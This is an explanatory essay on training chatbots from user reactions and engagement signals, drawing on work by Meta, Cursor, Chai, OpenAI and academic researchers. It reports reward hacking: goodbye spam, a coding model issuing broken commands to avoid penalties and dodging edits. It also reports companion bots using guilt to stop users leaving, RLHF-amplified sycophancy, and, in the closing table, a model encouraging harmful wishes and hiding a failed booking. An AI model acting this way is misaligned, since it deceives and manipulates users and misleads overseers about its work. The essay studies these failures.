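It also produced reward hacking, in which the model raised its score without serving the reward's purpose. The aggressive version overused farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart reaction. When one user repeatedly typed gibberish, the chatbot said goodbye every time. The KL penalty did not prevent this, probably because adding a farewell requires only a small change in the model's probabilities. The researchers suggest counting P[Love] only when the helpfulness score is also high, so that a goodbye in the middle of a conversation would earn nothing.

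They report no retention figures for the live test, so the paper doesn't establish whether the extra hearts brought anyone back.

### What a score of 0.5 means

Because hearts are rare, Meta raised their share of the training data from 0.1% to 10%. This required 100,000 hearts, which would take about 100 million messages to collect at the natural rate.

The scores that come out are far too high to be real probabilities. If Meta sampled at random from the messages with hearts and from those without, a score $s$ can be converted back into a real chance $p$ by adjusting the odds:

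$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{0.001/0.999}{0.1/0.9} \approx \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{1}{111}$$

A P[Love] score of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1 in the training data. Dividing those odds by 111 gives a real chance of about 0.9% that the answer gets a heart, which is still nine times the average. A score of 0.1 corresponds to a chance of 0.1%, and a score of 0.9 to about 7.5%.

The correction doesn't change the ranking of answers, because it divides all the odds by the same number. An answer that scores higher than another also has a higher real chance of a heart. When the chatbot writes four answers and training keeps the one with the highest score, it keeps the same answer whether the scores are inflated or corrected.

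Comparing chatbots by their average scores is less safe, because the one with the higher average can earn fewer hearts. If one chatbot's two answers both score 0.5 and another's score 0.05 and 0.9, the first has the higher average (0.5 against 0.475), but the second would earn about four times as many hearts, nearly all of them from the answer that scored 0.9. Meta compared versions by their average scores, and the correlation of 0.95 suggests that this caused little trouble in practice.

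### Who reacts and what silence means

P[Love] treats every message without a heart as a 0. That is correct for predicting hearts, but a developer who reads a low score as dissatisfaction is making a further assumption. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, express the problem as:

$$Y = Y^* \times T$$

$Y^*$ is 1 if the user was satisfied, and $T$ is 1 if the user is disposed to act on that satisfaction, for example by copying the answer. The log records $Y$, which is 1 only if the user was satisfied and acted. A 0 might come from someone who disliked the answer or from someone who liked it but did nothing.

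How often people act on a response also depends on the kind of conversation. Suppose a factual answer satisfies 60% of readers and half of those copy it, so 30% of all readers copy it. A comforting chat satisfies 90%, but only one in a hundred of those copies anything, which is 0.9% of all readers. A reward model trained on copying would rate the chat far lower, although more people liked it. Heart reactions favour emotional conversations instead, because that is where people mostly leave them. The developer's choice of signal therefore partly determines which kinds of conversation the model gets better at.

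Wang and colleagues propose ImplicitRM, which estimates how satisfying each answer is and how likely people are to act on it, then uses both estimates to calculate how likely each silent user is to have been satisfied. They prove that this removes the bias if the resulting probabilities are right. That condition is hard to meet because the same behaviour can fit very different levels of satisfaction. A copying rate of 6%, for example, could mean that an answer satisfied 60% of users and a tenth of them copied it, or that it satisfied 10% and six in ten of them copied it. The researchers tested their method on datasets with known ratings, which they hid according to rules they had set themselves. They could therefore check the results against the true ratings, which developers working from real logs usually don't have.

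A few enthusiasts can also have a large influence. Someone who leaves a heart on every tenth message supplies 100 times as many hearts per message as the average user. People also often give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the clarifying question before it. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a Meta paper on character chatbots, kept such scores out of direct reinforcement learning because of several biases, including this one.

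Developers can learn from users who give no feedback by recording behaviour that everyone produces. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), mouse movements and gaze counted for more in a reward model than response length, which is often the strongest feature in such models. But a long look at a paragraph could mean interest or confusion, so developers still have to guess what the user thought.

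### Learning from the next message

Users can explain in their next message what was wrong with an answer, which they can't do with a heart reaction. Most follow-ups don't judge the answer, however. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-ups from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. About 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. Satisfied users rarely say so and usually just make their next request.

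Liu and colleagues found much more feedback in 109 conversations they labelled by hand, some of them from the same collection. In longer conversations, more than half of the later messages contained feedback. The difference is probably mainly due to definitions. Liu and colleagues counted rephrasing a request or asking for a missing detail as negative feedback, while Peng and colleagues looked for explicit verdicts. Two people applying the same definitions agreed fairly well. GPT-4o-mini, which Liu and colleagues used to label conversations automatically, missed nearly two-thirds of the messages that contained feedback, and about four in ten of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

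Training on user feedback can reinforce the wrong behaviour even when each message is labelled correctly. Liu and colleagues found that prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When they read these prompts, they saw that users tended to praise the model for answering inappropriate requests it could have refused.

Peng and colleagues found the reverse problem, in which people complained about correct refusals. They corrected 572 labels based on such complaints in a dataset of about 186,000. With the corrections, their smaller reward model preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer 90.4% of the time, compared with 28.5% without them. Errors in about 0.3% of the data were enough to make the model usually prefer the harmful answer, which suggests that a developer can't rely on the volume of feedback to outweigh a few unfair complaints.

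Their labels also treat engagement as a sign of quality. On their four-point scale, a relevant follow-up question counts as "positive engagement" and earns 3 points, more than a correction and less than open praise. If the man who can't sleep asks "But what if I wake up again at three?", the previous answer earns 3 points, whether he asked out of interest or because the answer left out what he needed. A chatbot trained on this scale could earn points by giving incomplete answers that prompt follow-up questions.

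Despite the noise, the resulting reward model did better than all eight conventional reward models in the comparison on a difficult test of whether style affects a model's judgements, scoring 69.7% against 62.8% for the best of them. It was weaker on the general benchmark RewardBench, scoring 86.0% against the best model's 95.1%. Training on the same amount of data from ten times as many users gave better results.

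Training a chatbot directly on the verdicts has worked less reliably. KTO can use unpaired labels, but it can't correct labels that are wrong about the user's reaction. When Liu and colleagues applied it to labels extracted from real conversations, Mistral-7B improved on both benchmarks, though on one set of conversations the gain on the harder benchmark was negligible. Vicuna-7B barely changed on the short questions and got worse on the longer ones, falling from 26.0 to 21.3 or 24.3 depending on the source of the conversations.

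Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid labels altogether. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, the model answers in a full sentence, and the user complains. The researchers show the same model the complaint and recalculate how likely it would have been to write each word of its original answer. The signal for each word (strictly, each token) $y_i$ is:

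$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $o$ is the user's next message and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer already written. The surplus words become less likely when the complaint is added to the model's context, so training discourages them. If the next message is about something else, the probabilities hardly change, so the model learns almost nothing from most neutral follow-ups.

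Training on 14,000 conversations that mostly contained feedback modestly raised Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 49.3% to 51.9%. Training on unfiltered conversations raised it to only 50.7% and slightly lowered performance on hard mathematics and coding prompts. The method was much better at adapting a model to one person. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a smaller model beat its original version over 85% of the time after just 50 exchanges.

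That speed could be a problem. The researchers show that, under idealised assumptions, the method maximises whatever the user in the conversation wants. They warn that follow-ups could reward evasive, misleading or rule-breaking answers, and that the method alone can't distinguish a harmless preference from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

### Accepted and kept code

Programmers can often check an answer by running it, which makes their reactions better evidence of whether it worked. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that suggests the user's next edit, and the user accepts it by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected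 reward for making a suggestion is:

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The expected reward is positive only when $p$ is above 25%, so the model does best by making no suggestion when it is less sure than that. The model decides when to stay silent, but Cursor set this threshold through the rewards it chose. A larger penalty for rejection would raise the threshold, and the model would make fewer suggestions.

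Cursor collects fresh data from each new version within about two hours, because this kind of training needs reactions to the model's current behaviour. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. People therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$) and had to dismiss far fewer. Here, training on behaviour made a product interrupt its users less, mainly because the reward penalised unwanted suggestions, whereas a reward based on hearts has no such penalty.

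Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes signals such as whether an edit stays in the code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied reply. In an A/B test, edits persisted 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Cursor can release a new version every five hours.

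Composer's training also produced reward hacking. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued a broken command, so the model could avoid a penalty by issuing one on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor began counting these examples as failures. Later, the model started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because code it never wrote couldn't lower its score. The rate of editing fell steeply until Cursor changed the reward. Meta's training for hearts, by contrast, had roughly halved the chatbot's follow-up questions. Neither the increase nor the decrease reflected how many questions users wanted.

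Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that it is harder to fool real users than to game a benchmark, and that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. That condition can fail even in programming, where a person will delete code that crashes but may keep code with a security hole for months. Users can also criticise a coding assistant unfairly, for example by complaining after it has followed their instructions correctly. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) handles this by labelling what the user expressed separately from whether the criticism was fair.

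*Learning through Discernment* (2026) recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result, and ignoring unclear reactions. By this rule, a developer could trust a programmer who has run the code much more than a man rating sleep advice on the night he gets it. He could judge the advice better after a week, but the feedback button is offered that night. The paper also points out that politeness doesn't affect actions, since someone who gives up on a purchase doesn't buy.

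### The GPT-5 router

Users' behaviour can also train the system that decides which model answers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to send each request either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons at length. According to *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI continuously trained the router on when users switched models, how often they preferred each response, and measured correctness. The announcement did not explain how much each signal counted.

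A user's switch between models is fairly informative, because someone who gets a quick answer and then selects the reasoning model probably thought the first answer was too shallow. But a person who believes a wrong answer has no reason to switch, so the router needs the correctness measure to catch mistakes that users miss.

According to Sam Altman, the router increased the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. OpenAI withdrew it for free users and subscribers to the cheaper Go plan in December 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, drawing on reporting by WIRED, cites an unnamed source who said that the router had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning models can take minutes to respond. The extra reasoning was also expensive. If the source is right,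 OpenAI withdrew a router trained partly on correctness from most users because fewer people were coming back each day.

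## Training social chatbots for engagement

People use social chatbots, which play a friend, a partner or a fictional character, for the conversation itself, whereas users of a coding assistant mostly want to spend less time with it. Developers of social chatbots often say openly that they train for engagement. In 2023, Chai Research published a detailed account of how it does this for its companion app, Chai. Meta published one in 2026 for the characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

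### Chai's reward for keeping people talking

Chai's chatbot was a 6-billion-parameter model that the company had trained further on novels, because ordinary conversation data made its replies bland. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, then trained a small reward model to recognise engaging replies. They took their labels straight from what users did next:

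- **Continuation:** a reply counts as engaging if the user goes on to send a set number of further messages.
- **No retry:** a reply counts as engaging unless the user asks for a different one.
- **Stars:** the app asks users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, and a reply counts as engaging if it gets enough of them.

The chatbot wrote four replies to each message, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. The reward model did not change the chatbot's weights. To test this method, the researchers assigned separate groups of new users to different reward models, or to none, and followed them for 30 days. The changes below are relative to the group without a reward model.

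| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retries | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The reward for continuation lengthened conversations the most but improved retention the least. A reply can prompt another message without giving the user a reason to come back, whereas a reply the user accepts at the first attempt has probably given them something they wanted. Conversation length alone is therefore a poor target, even for a company that cares only about retention.

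The 30% gain is relative, so if 10 in 100 users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the reward model would have raised that to 13. Irvine and colleagues don't give the actual rate. The paper reads like a draft, with a few results still written as "X%". Its abstract links the retention gain to conversations up to 70% longer, but the version with the best retention lengthened them by only 16.8%. Still, the retention gain is many times its stated uncertainty of 4.5 points, and it grew over the month.

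Explicit ratings were much less useful. About 84% of them were four stars, and a reward model targeting four stars had no clear effect on conversation length. A model targeting at least two stars, which mostly means avoiding bad replies, lengthened conversations by 8.7%.

Using ten times as much user data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while using a reward model ten times larger added 5.

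Chai later trained the chatbot itself on these goals. According to Chai Research's published timeline, the company used reinforcement learning in May 2023 to make chat sessions less likely to end. A month later it had a reward model trained on 100 million signals to reduce retries and lengthen sessions. In November 2025 it began research on larger models with the goal of "increasing user revenue and screentime". It reports that both rose by 25% when it released such models in December. The timeline does not describe a test design for these figures.

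Engagement with a chatbot depends partly on things other than what it says. Irvine and colleagues found, for example, that delaying replies by one second shortened conversations by 3%. This is evidence against the claim on Chai Research's *Applied Research* page that engagement and revenue rise only when the AI gets better, which would make engagement a fair measure of quality.

### Meta's training cycle

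*CharacterFlywheel* covers 15 versions of the model behind Meta's user-created characters, all built from Llama models. Meta tested the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight between August 2024 and March 2025. The paper states the goal as improving engagement "breadth and depth". Each version went through roughly the same cycle:

1. Meta collects conversations from the product and from internal testers, filters out unsafe or identifying material and removes near-duplicates. It then balances the rest, so that no character supplies more than 3% of the conversations and at least 10% are opening exchanges.
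2. Annotators read these conversations, or chat with a character themselves, and rank pairs of replies by how engaging they are. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor replies.
3. Meta trains reward models on the rankings, and other models to predict what users will do.
4. Candidate models write several replies to real users' messages. If the best-scoring reply passes a threshold, Meta adds it to the training data. This step is called rejection sampling.
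5. Meta fine-tunes the model on that data, fixes urgent safety and style problems with a small round of DPO, and then uses reinforcement learning.
6. A seven-day A/B test compares the new model with the current one, usually with 10% of traffic on each.

The main reward came from the annotators' rankings, and users' behaviour played a much smaller part. Meta tried predicting five user reactions to a reply: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, leaving a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and writing feedback. It kept only the predictions for continuation and thumbs-up, and used them only to help rank candidate replies in rejection sampling.

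Besides the bias against clarifying questions, Meta found that people often press thumbs-up at the end of a chat, while exchanging thanks and good wishes. A model trained on thumbs-up therefore learns to flatter, much as the chatbot trained on hearts learned to say goodbye. The models that predicted reactions also relied on shortcuts, scoring a reply by the kind of conversation or by the good mood earlier replies had created.

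However, Meta asked the annotators which reply was more engaging, so their rankings were not an independent check on engagement. An annotator using that criterion has little reason to pick the reply that tells the man who can't sleep to put his phone in another room. In a small comparison, predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up largely agreed with the reward model trained on the annotators' rankings.

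User conversations were valuable to Meta even though reactions made a poor reward. In one A/B test, a model trained on messages sent to the latest version beat one trained on messages sent to older versions, by 10.6% in depth and 1.6% in breadth. The annotators' judgements also went out of date quickly. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 picked the better reply only 50.3% of the time in live chats that annotators held for the October batch, about the same as chance. Meta therefore had to keep collecting both conversations and rankings.

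### How Meta measures breadth and depth

Engagement breadth is the average share of the test period in which people use the product. For each user $i$ and each day $d$, $Y_{i,d}$ is 1 if the person engaged and 0 if they didn't. (The paper says "evaluation periods", but its appendix implies that these are days.) With $n$ users and a test of $|\mathcal{D}|$ days:

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{d \in \mathcal{D}} Y_{i,d}\right)$$

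Engagement depth is the average amount of use among people who used the product at all. $S_i$ is the person's total use over the test, such as the number of messages they sent, and $A_i$ is 1 if that total is above zero:

$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

Meta reports each result as a lift, the percentage by which the new model's group exceeds the current model's group.

Suppose a group has four users. In one week, the first is active every day and sends 100 messages, the second is active on three days and sends 20, and the other two do nothing. Breadth, the share of possible user-days with activity, is 10 out of 28, or 36%. Depth, the number of messages per active user, is 120 divided by two, or 60. If one of the inactive users tries the chatbot once and sends three messages, breadth rises to 39% but depth falls to 41. If the second user instead does nothing that week, breadth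 falls to 25% and depth rises to 100. A model can therefore raise depth by driving away casual users, so a gain in depth is convincing only if breadth does not fall.

### Results of the eight public releases

The brackets show 95% confidence intervals. The last two columns show how often Meta's reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the previous version's, on messages from the public and from internal testers.

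| Version | Breadth lift | Depth lift | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8, Aug 2024 | −0.4% (−1.7 to 1.0) | +3.5% (−0.8 to 8.0) | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9, Sep 2024 | +1.7% (0.7 to 2.8) | +1.4% (−3.0 to 6.0) | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10, Sep 2024 | +2.1% (0.9 to 3.3) | +3.8% (0.4 to 7.3) | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11, Oct 2024 | +4.5% (3.5 to 5.5) | +18.2% (15.8 to 20.7) | 66.5% | 63.7% |
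| V12, Nov 2024 | +0.05% (−0.4 to 0.5) | −2.9% (−5.6 to −0.2) | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13, Jan 2025 | +2.1% (1.6 to 2.7) | +19.4% (17.2 to 21.7) | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14, Feb 2025 | +8.8% (6.5 to 11.2) | +11.2% (7.4 to 15.2) | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15, Mar 2025 | +0.4% (−0.1 to 0.9) | +5.0% (4.0 to 6.0) | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Six of the eight releases improved both breadth and depth. The paper gives the figure as seven, which is correct only for each measure separately, because V8 lost a little breadth and V12 lost depth. In four of the six (V10, V11, V13 and V14), both gains were clearly larger than chance would explain.

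These are still large effects for changes that users may not have noticed. If every lift had lasted and each version had replaced the one before it, depth would have risen by about 74% and breadth by about 21% over the eight releases. Meta reports a strong upward trend in total engagement, but says model updates don't account for all of it.

Image generation accounted for some of the gain. In V9, characters began making images on request, which alone raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version, about as much as the whole release did. In V10, characters also began sending images unprompted when the model predicted that one would enrich the conversation. Meta calls this the main driver of engagement in that release.

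### How version 12 failed

Meta's reward model rated V12 as the company's best release yet, but in the live test users sent less and were active about as often as before. The reward model had scored V12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on user traffic, but only 43.7% of the time on internal traffic. Meta concluded that V12 had overfitted. Reinforcement learning had pushed the chatbot towards replies unlike those the reward model had been trained to score, so its high scores for them were unreliable.

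Meta responded by aiming for win rates of about 60% and treating anything above 65% as a warning. Meta says later versions kept to this limit, but V14 reached 68.1% on user traffic and had the largest breadth gain of any release. V11 also exceeded the limit and did very well. A large gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign, since the gap was 27 points for V12 and at most 11 for any other version.

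The paper also cites V12 as a reason for keeping predictions of user behaviour out of reinforcement learning. This suggests that V12 was trained directly on those predictions, although the paper doesn't say so.

Meta caught V12's failure because its live test measured engagement, which fell, so the company changed course. A version that raised engagement by making people worse off would have passed the same test.

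### Changes in tone, refusals and skills

The characters became more cheerful and more likely to go along with users. An automated judge rated 47% of V1's replies and 63% of V8's as positive in sentiment. The share of replies without a preachy tone rose from 76% in V4 to 95% in V11. The average reply also shortened from 68 tokens (pieces of words) in V8 to 45 in V15.

Needless refusals, such as a pirate character declining to talk about sword fights, fell sharply. Meta's detailed results put the rate on user traffic at 48.8% for V9, 14.9% for V14 and 20.4% for V15, though the main text gives much lower figures, with a drop from over 20% to under 5%. Meta also ran safety checks before each release, but its detailed results include no rate for the opposite error, in which a character goes along with something it should refuse.

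Chatbots can pick up habits from old conversations even when nobody has rewarded those habits. In one experiment, Meta hid all emojis from the reward model so that it could not favour them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages in the chat.

The effect on other skills was mixed. V7 scored lower than the Llama model it was built from on a hard mathematics benchmark (50.5% against 68.0%) and on a test of basic programming (66.6% against 86.0%). By V14, the mathematics score had partly recovered, to 58.7%, and general knowledge was slightly above the Llama model's level, but the programming score had fallen further, to 55.8%. Few people ask a character chatbot to write code, so the decline in programming may have affected users little.

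### Engagement and social value

Meta justifies training on engagement partly by the lack of an alternative. A developer can check an answer to a maths problem, but there is no correct reply to someone who wants to chat. Meta describes these conversations as centred on "entertainment, social connections and well-being", and the popularity of companion apps suggests that people want good ones. People can leave a chat at any time, so staying is some evidence that they value it.

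Gains in steerability, meaning how well a character follows the personality and instructions its creator gave it, also support Meta's case. When testers mildly challenged the characters, the share of replies that broke these instructions fell from 26.6% in V2 to 5.8% in V8. On a broader set of tests, it fell from about 27% to 16%. Meta also cites a rise from 59.2% to 84.8% on a general instruction-following test, but the original Llama model scored 87.5%, so that gain looks more like a recovery. Still, characters that stay in role give people more of what they asked for, and training for engagement didn't prevent this improvement.

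The paper has no measure of whether users were better off. Meta did not ask them whether they felt less lonely, slept well, saw their friends or thought their time was well spent. "Positive sentiment" describes the character's words, not the user's mood. In the paper, Meta treats engagement as a sign of social value without testing the connection.

The seven-day A/B tests were too short to show long-term effects. Users might enjoy a livelier character for a week but tire of it after a month, or they might grow more attached to it. If someone gradually stops calling a friend because the chatbot is easier to talk to, the effect could take months to appear, and Meta's measures would record only the extra messages.

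Longer studies have reached different conclusions. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed chatbot users twice, and 439 people answered the second survey. Those who interacted more intensively with their chatbots at first tended to be more socially engaged with them later. Sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. These are correlations, and some people may have turned to a chatbot because they were already withdrawing from others.

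*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to use a companion chatbot or play word games. Among those who answered a survey four weeks after the study ended, 22% of the chatbot group had used the chatbot again, while 62% of the word-game group had played the games again. Companion chatbots are therefore not habit-forming for everyone. But the risk is presumably greatest for people who seek out a chatbot rather than being assigned one, and their conversations make up most of the data that companion apps train on.

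### How other companion apps keep users

MiniMax, which makes the role-play apps Talkie and Xingye, used to judge new models much as Meta does. According to MiniMax's *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live*, until mid-2024 it relied on A/B tests of how long users stayed with the app, how long they chatted and how many turns they took. The tests were slow, and long-term users often objected when a new model changed the voice of a character they were attached to, even if the model was better. A week-long test can therefore make a better model look worse, and it can also favour a model because it is new.

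MiniMax now has annotators use the apps in place of ordinary users, and trains on filtered data about their behaviour. It found that session length predicted satisfaction well, and the number of turns less well. Training on the raw signals made models produce "clickbait" or increasingly bland, average replies, so MiniMax discards examples that drew engagement but fail a basic quality check. It also penalises replies that lack a "hook" inviting the user to answer. Such an invitation may simply be polite in a shared story, but it also prolongs the conversation.

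Meta has reportedly gone further and had characters start conversations. SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025) describes a Business Insider report on "Project Omni", which trained AI Studio chatbots to send follow-up messages. According to the training guidelines, as reported in Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, this would help improve "re-engagement and user retention". The Decoder reports that a chatbot could write only to someone who had sent it at least five messages in 14 days, and could follow up only once. Those limits are fairly tight, but a person who answers such a message presumably counts as active that day, so the feature could raise engagement breadth without improving the conversations.

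Some companion apps also try to stop people leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports on 1,200 short chats across six apps, in which GPT-4o played a user and said goodbye after four exchanges. The app's reply used guilt, curiosity or pressure to delay the exit in 59% of chats on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. None of the replies on Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, did this.

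These figures don't show that training for engagement caused the behaviour. Chai had trained its model to make sessions less likely to end, yet it had the lowest rate of the five apps that used these tactics. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a character written as a jealous lover might object to a goodbye without being trained for engagement. That explanation fits Replika less well, since it offers a single supportive companion. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics come from training or from developers' instructions to the model.

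In an experiment, manipulative replies kept people chatting after they had said goodbye. The 1,161 participants talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from companion apps. After a plain farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for another 16 seconds. When the chatbot said it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they sent an average of 3.6 more messages and stayed for another 98 seconds. The other four tactics had smaller effects, but all kept people longer than the plain farewell did.

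The researchers found that curiosity and anger explained part of the extra engagement, but enjoyment explained none of it. Among people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. Under Meta's continuation signal, each of those messages would count as a success if it arrived within ten minutes.

A company that also tracked retention would catch some of this. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these farewells and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 46 after a neutral farewell, 43 after the promise of one more thing, and 74 after a reply in which the chatbot grabbed the user's arm and refused to let go. If real users behave the same way, a developer that selects models on both conversation length and retention would tend to drop the arm-grabbing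 reply and keep the one that uses curiosity to delay people.

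## Where users' approval departs from their interests

A developer that trains a model on approval hopes the model will earn it by being useful. But an answer can also earn approval by influencing the person rating it, for example by flattering them, making a doubtful claim sound certain, or hiding a mistake they would have marked down. Training uses only the rating, so it rewards such an answer as much as a useful one with the same rating, whether or not the developer wants this.

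*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons why people approve of answers that don't serve them. People like agreement, and they rate an answer before its consequences arrive. If a chatbot tells a man who can't sleep that his nightly whisky is harmless, he may be pleased and press thumbs-up. Users also often can't see what the model did, especially when it operates other software for them. A few may reward bad behaviour on purpose.

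### How training amplifies a mild bias

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to put flattering or agreeing with the user ahead of the truth or the user's interests. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a convincing sycophantic answer over a correct one.

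Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does with such a bias. Suppose the starting model endorses a user's mistaken belief in a share $s$ of its answers. In the notation used earlier, a small amount of training changes that share by about:

$$\Delta s \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\, s(1-s)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{endorse}} - \bar r_{\text{other}}\big)$$

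The bracketed term is the average reward for answers that endorse the belief minus the average for answers that don't. Training increases sycophancy if this difference is positive and reduces it if people reward corrections more on average.

Training can greatly amplify a slight preference when $\beta$, the weight of the penalty for departing from the original model, is small. Suppose a model endorses a user's mistake 20% of the time before training, and people prefer the endorsement to a correction in 62% of comparisons. Training with $\beta = 0.25$ raises the share of endorsements to about 64%, assuming that all endorsements receive the same reward and so do all corrections. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they tested.

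However, sycophancy may begin before a model is trained on feedback. One early study found it in models that had only been pre-trained, but a later check on OpenAI's pre-trained models did not reproduce the result.

### Why more use need not mean more benefit

Developers may still face these problems if they rely on users' behaviour instead of their ratings. Doing so assumes that people's choices show what they want, an idea economists call revealed preference. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, question this assumption with the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of crisps. A host who refills the bowl may be giving the guest more of something they wish they could stop eating, whereas refilling a bowl of salad would probably be kind.

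They model a user as two selves. One is impulsive and reacts to whatever is in front of it, while the other thinks ahead. The researchers count only the second self's preferences as the person's real interests. They wrote the model for social media feeds, but it applies to a chatbot if each item in the feed becomes a reply:

- $\bar v$ is the average value of a reply to the thoughtful self.
- $W$ is the value of what the person could otherwise be doing, such as sleeping.
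- $q$ is the chance, after each reply, that the thoughtful self still wants more.
- $p$ is the chance that a reply tempts the impulsive self to carry on regardless.

A conversation then has two phases. The thoughtful self gets what it wants from an average of $1/(1-q)$ replies. After that, the impulsive self keeps going for an average of $p/(1-p)$ more, which are worth nothing to the thoughtful self and still cost $W$ each. If the person uses the chatbot at all, the expected length $T$ and net benefit $S$ are:

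$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

When $E[S]$ would be negative, the thoughtful self decides not to open the app. The table shows an example with $W = 1$ and $\bar v = 1.5$.

| Version of the chatbot | $p$ | $q$ | Average replies | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 5 |
| Useful for longer | 0 | 0.93 | 14 | 7 |
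| More tempting | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| Slightly more tempting still | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

A developer that sees only conversation length can't distinguish the version of its chatbot that helps people most from one that barely helps. As the chatbot becomes more tempting, engagement rises steadily until the user suddenly leaves. The longest conversations the developer can achieve this way average 15 replies, and at that point the user's net benefit is zero.

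Temptation isn't always bad, because a lively reply may be both harder to leave and more enjoyable. Suppose $\bar v$ rises by half of any increase in $p$. The user's net benefit then peaks at 6.5, with conversations of about 11 replies. Engagement peaks at nearly 20 replies, by which point the benefit is back to zero. Increasing engagement therefore helps the user at first, and the harm comes from maximising it.

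Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants to make users happy but misreads their behaviour, so these problems can arise even if the company isn't greedy. Their model is theoretical, however, and doesn't provide an estimate of $p$ for any real chatbot. The value may be smaller than for a video feed, since a chatbot user has to write something to continue. The model also assumes that people can predict whether a visit will be worthwhile. Someone who keeps misjudging that could keep returning to a chatbot that leaves them worse off, and their return visits would look like satisfaction.

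### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already received safety training, to find out what a model might learn from flawed feedback. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. In each round, the researchers labelled the best-rated conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated thumbs-down, then trained the chatbot on those labels with KTO. The updated chatbot held the next round of conversations. The experiment covered four settings, with about 128,000 different opening situations.

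| Setting | What won the simulated user's approval | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs or stealing | Encourage it, sometimes with advice on how to do it |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | Claim success, talk the user out of the trip, or carry on as if nothing had gone wrong |
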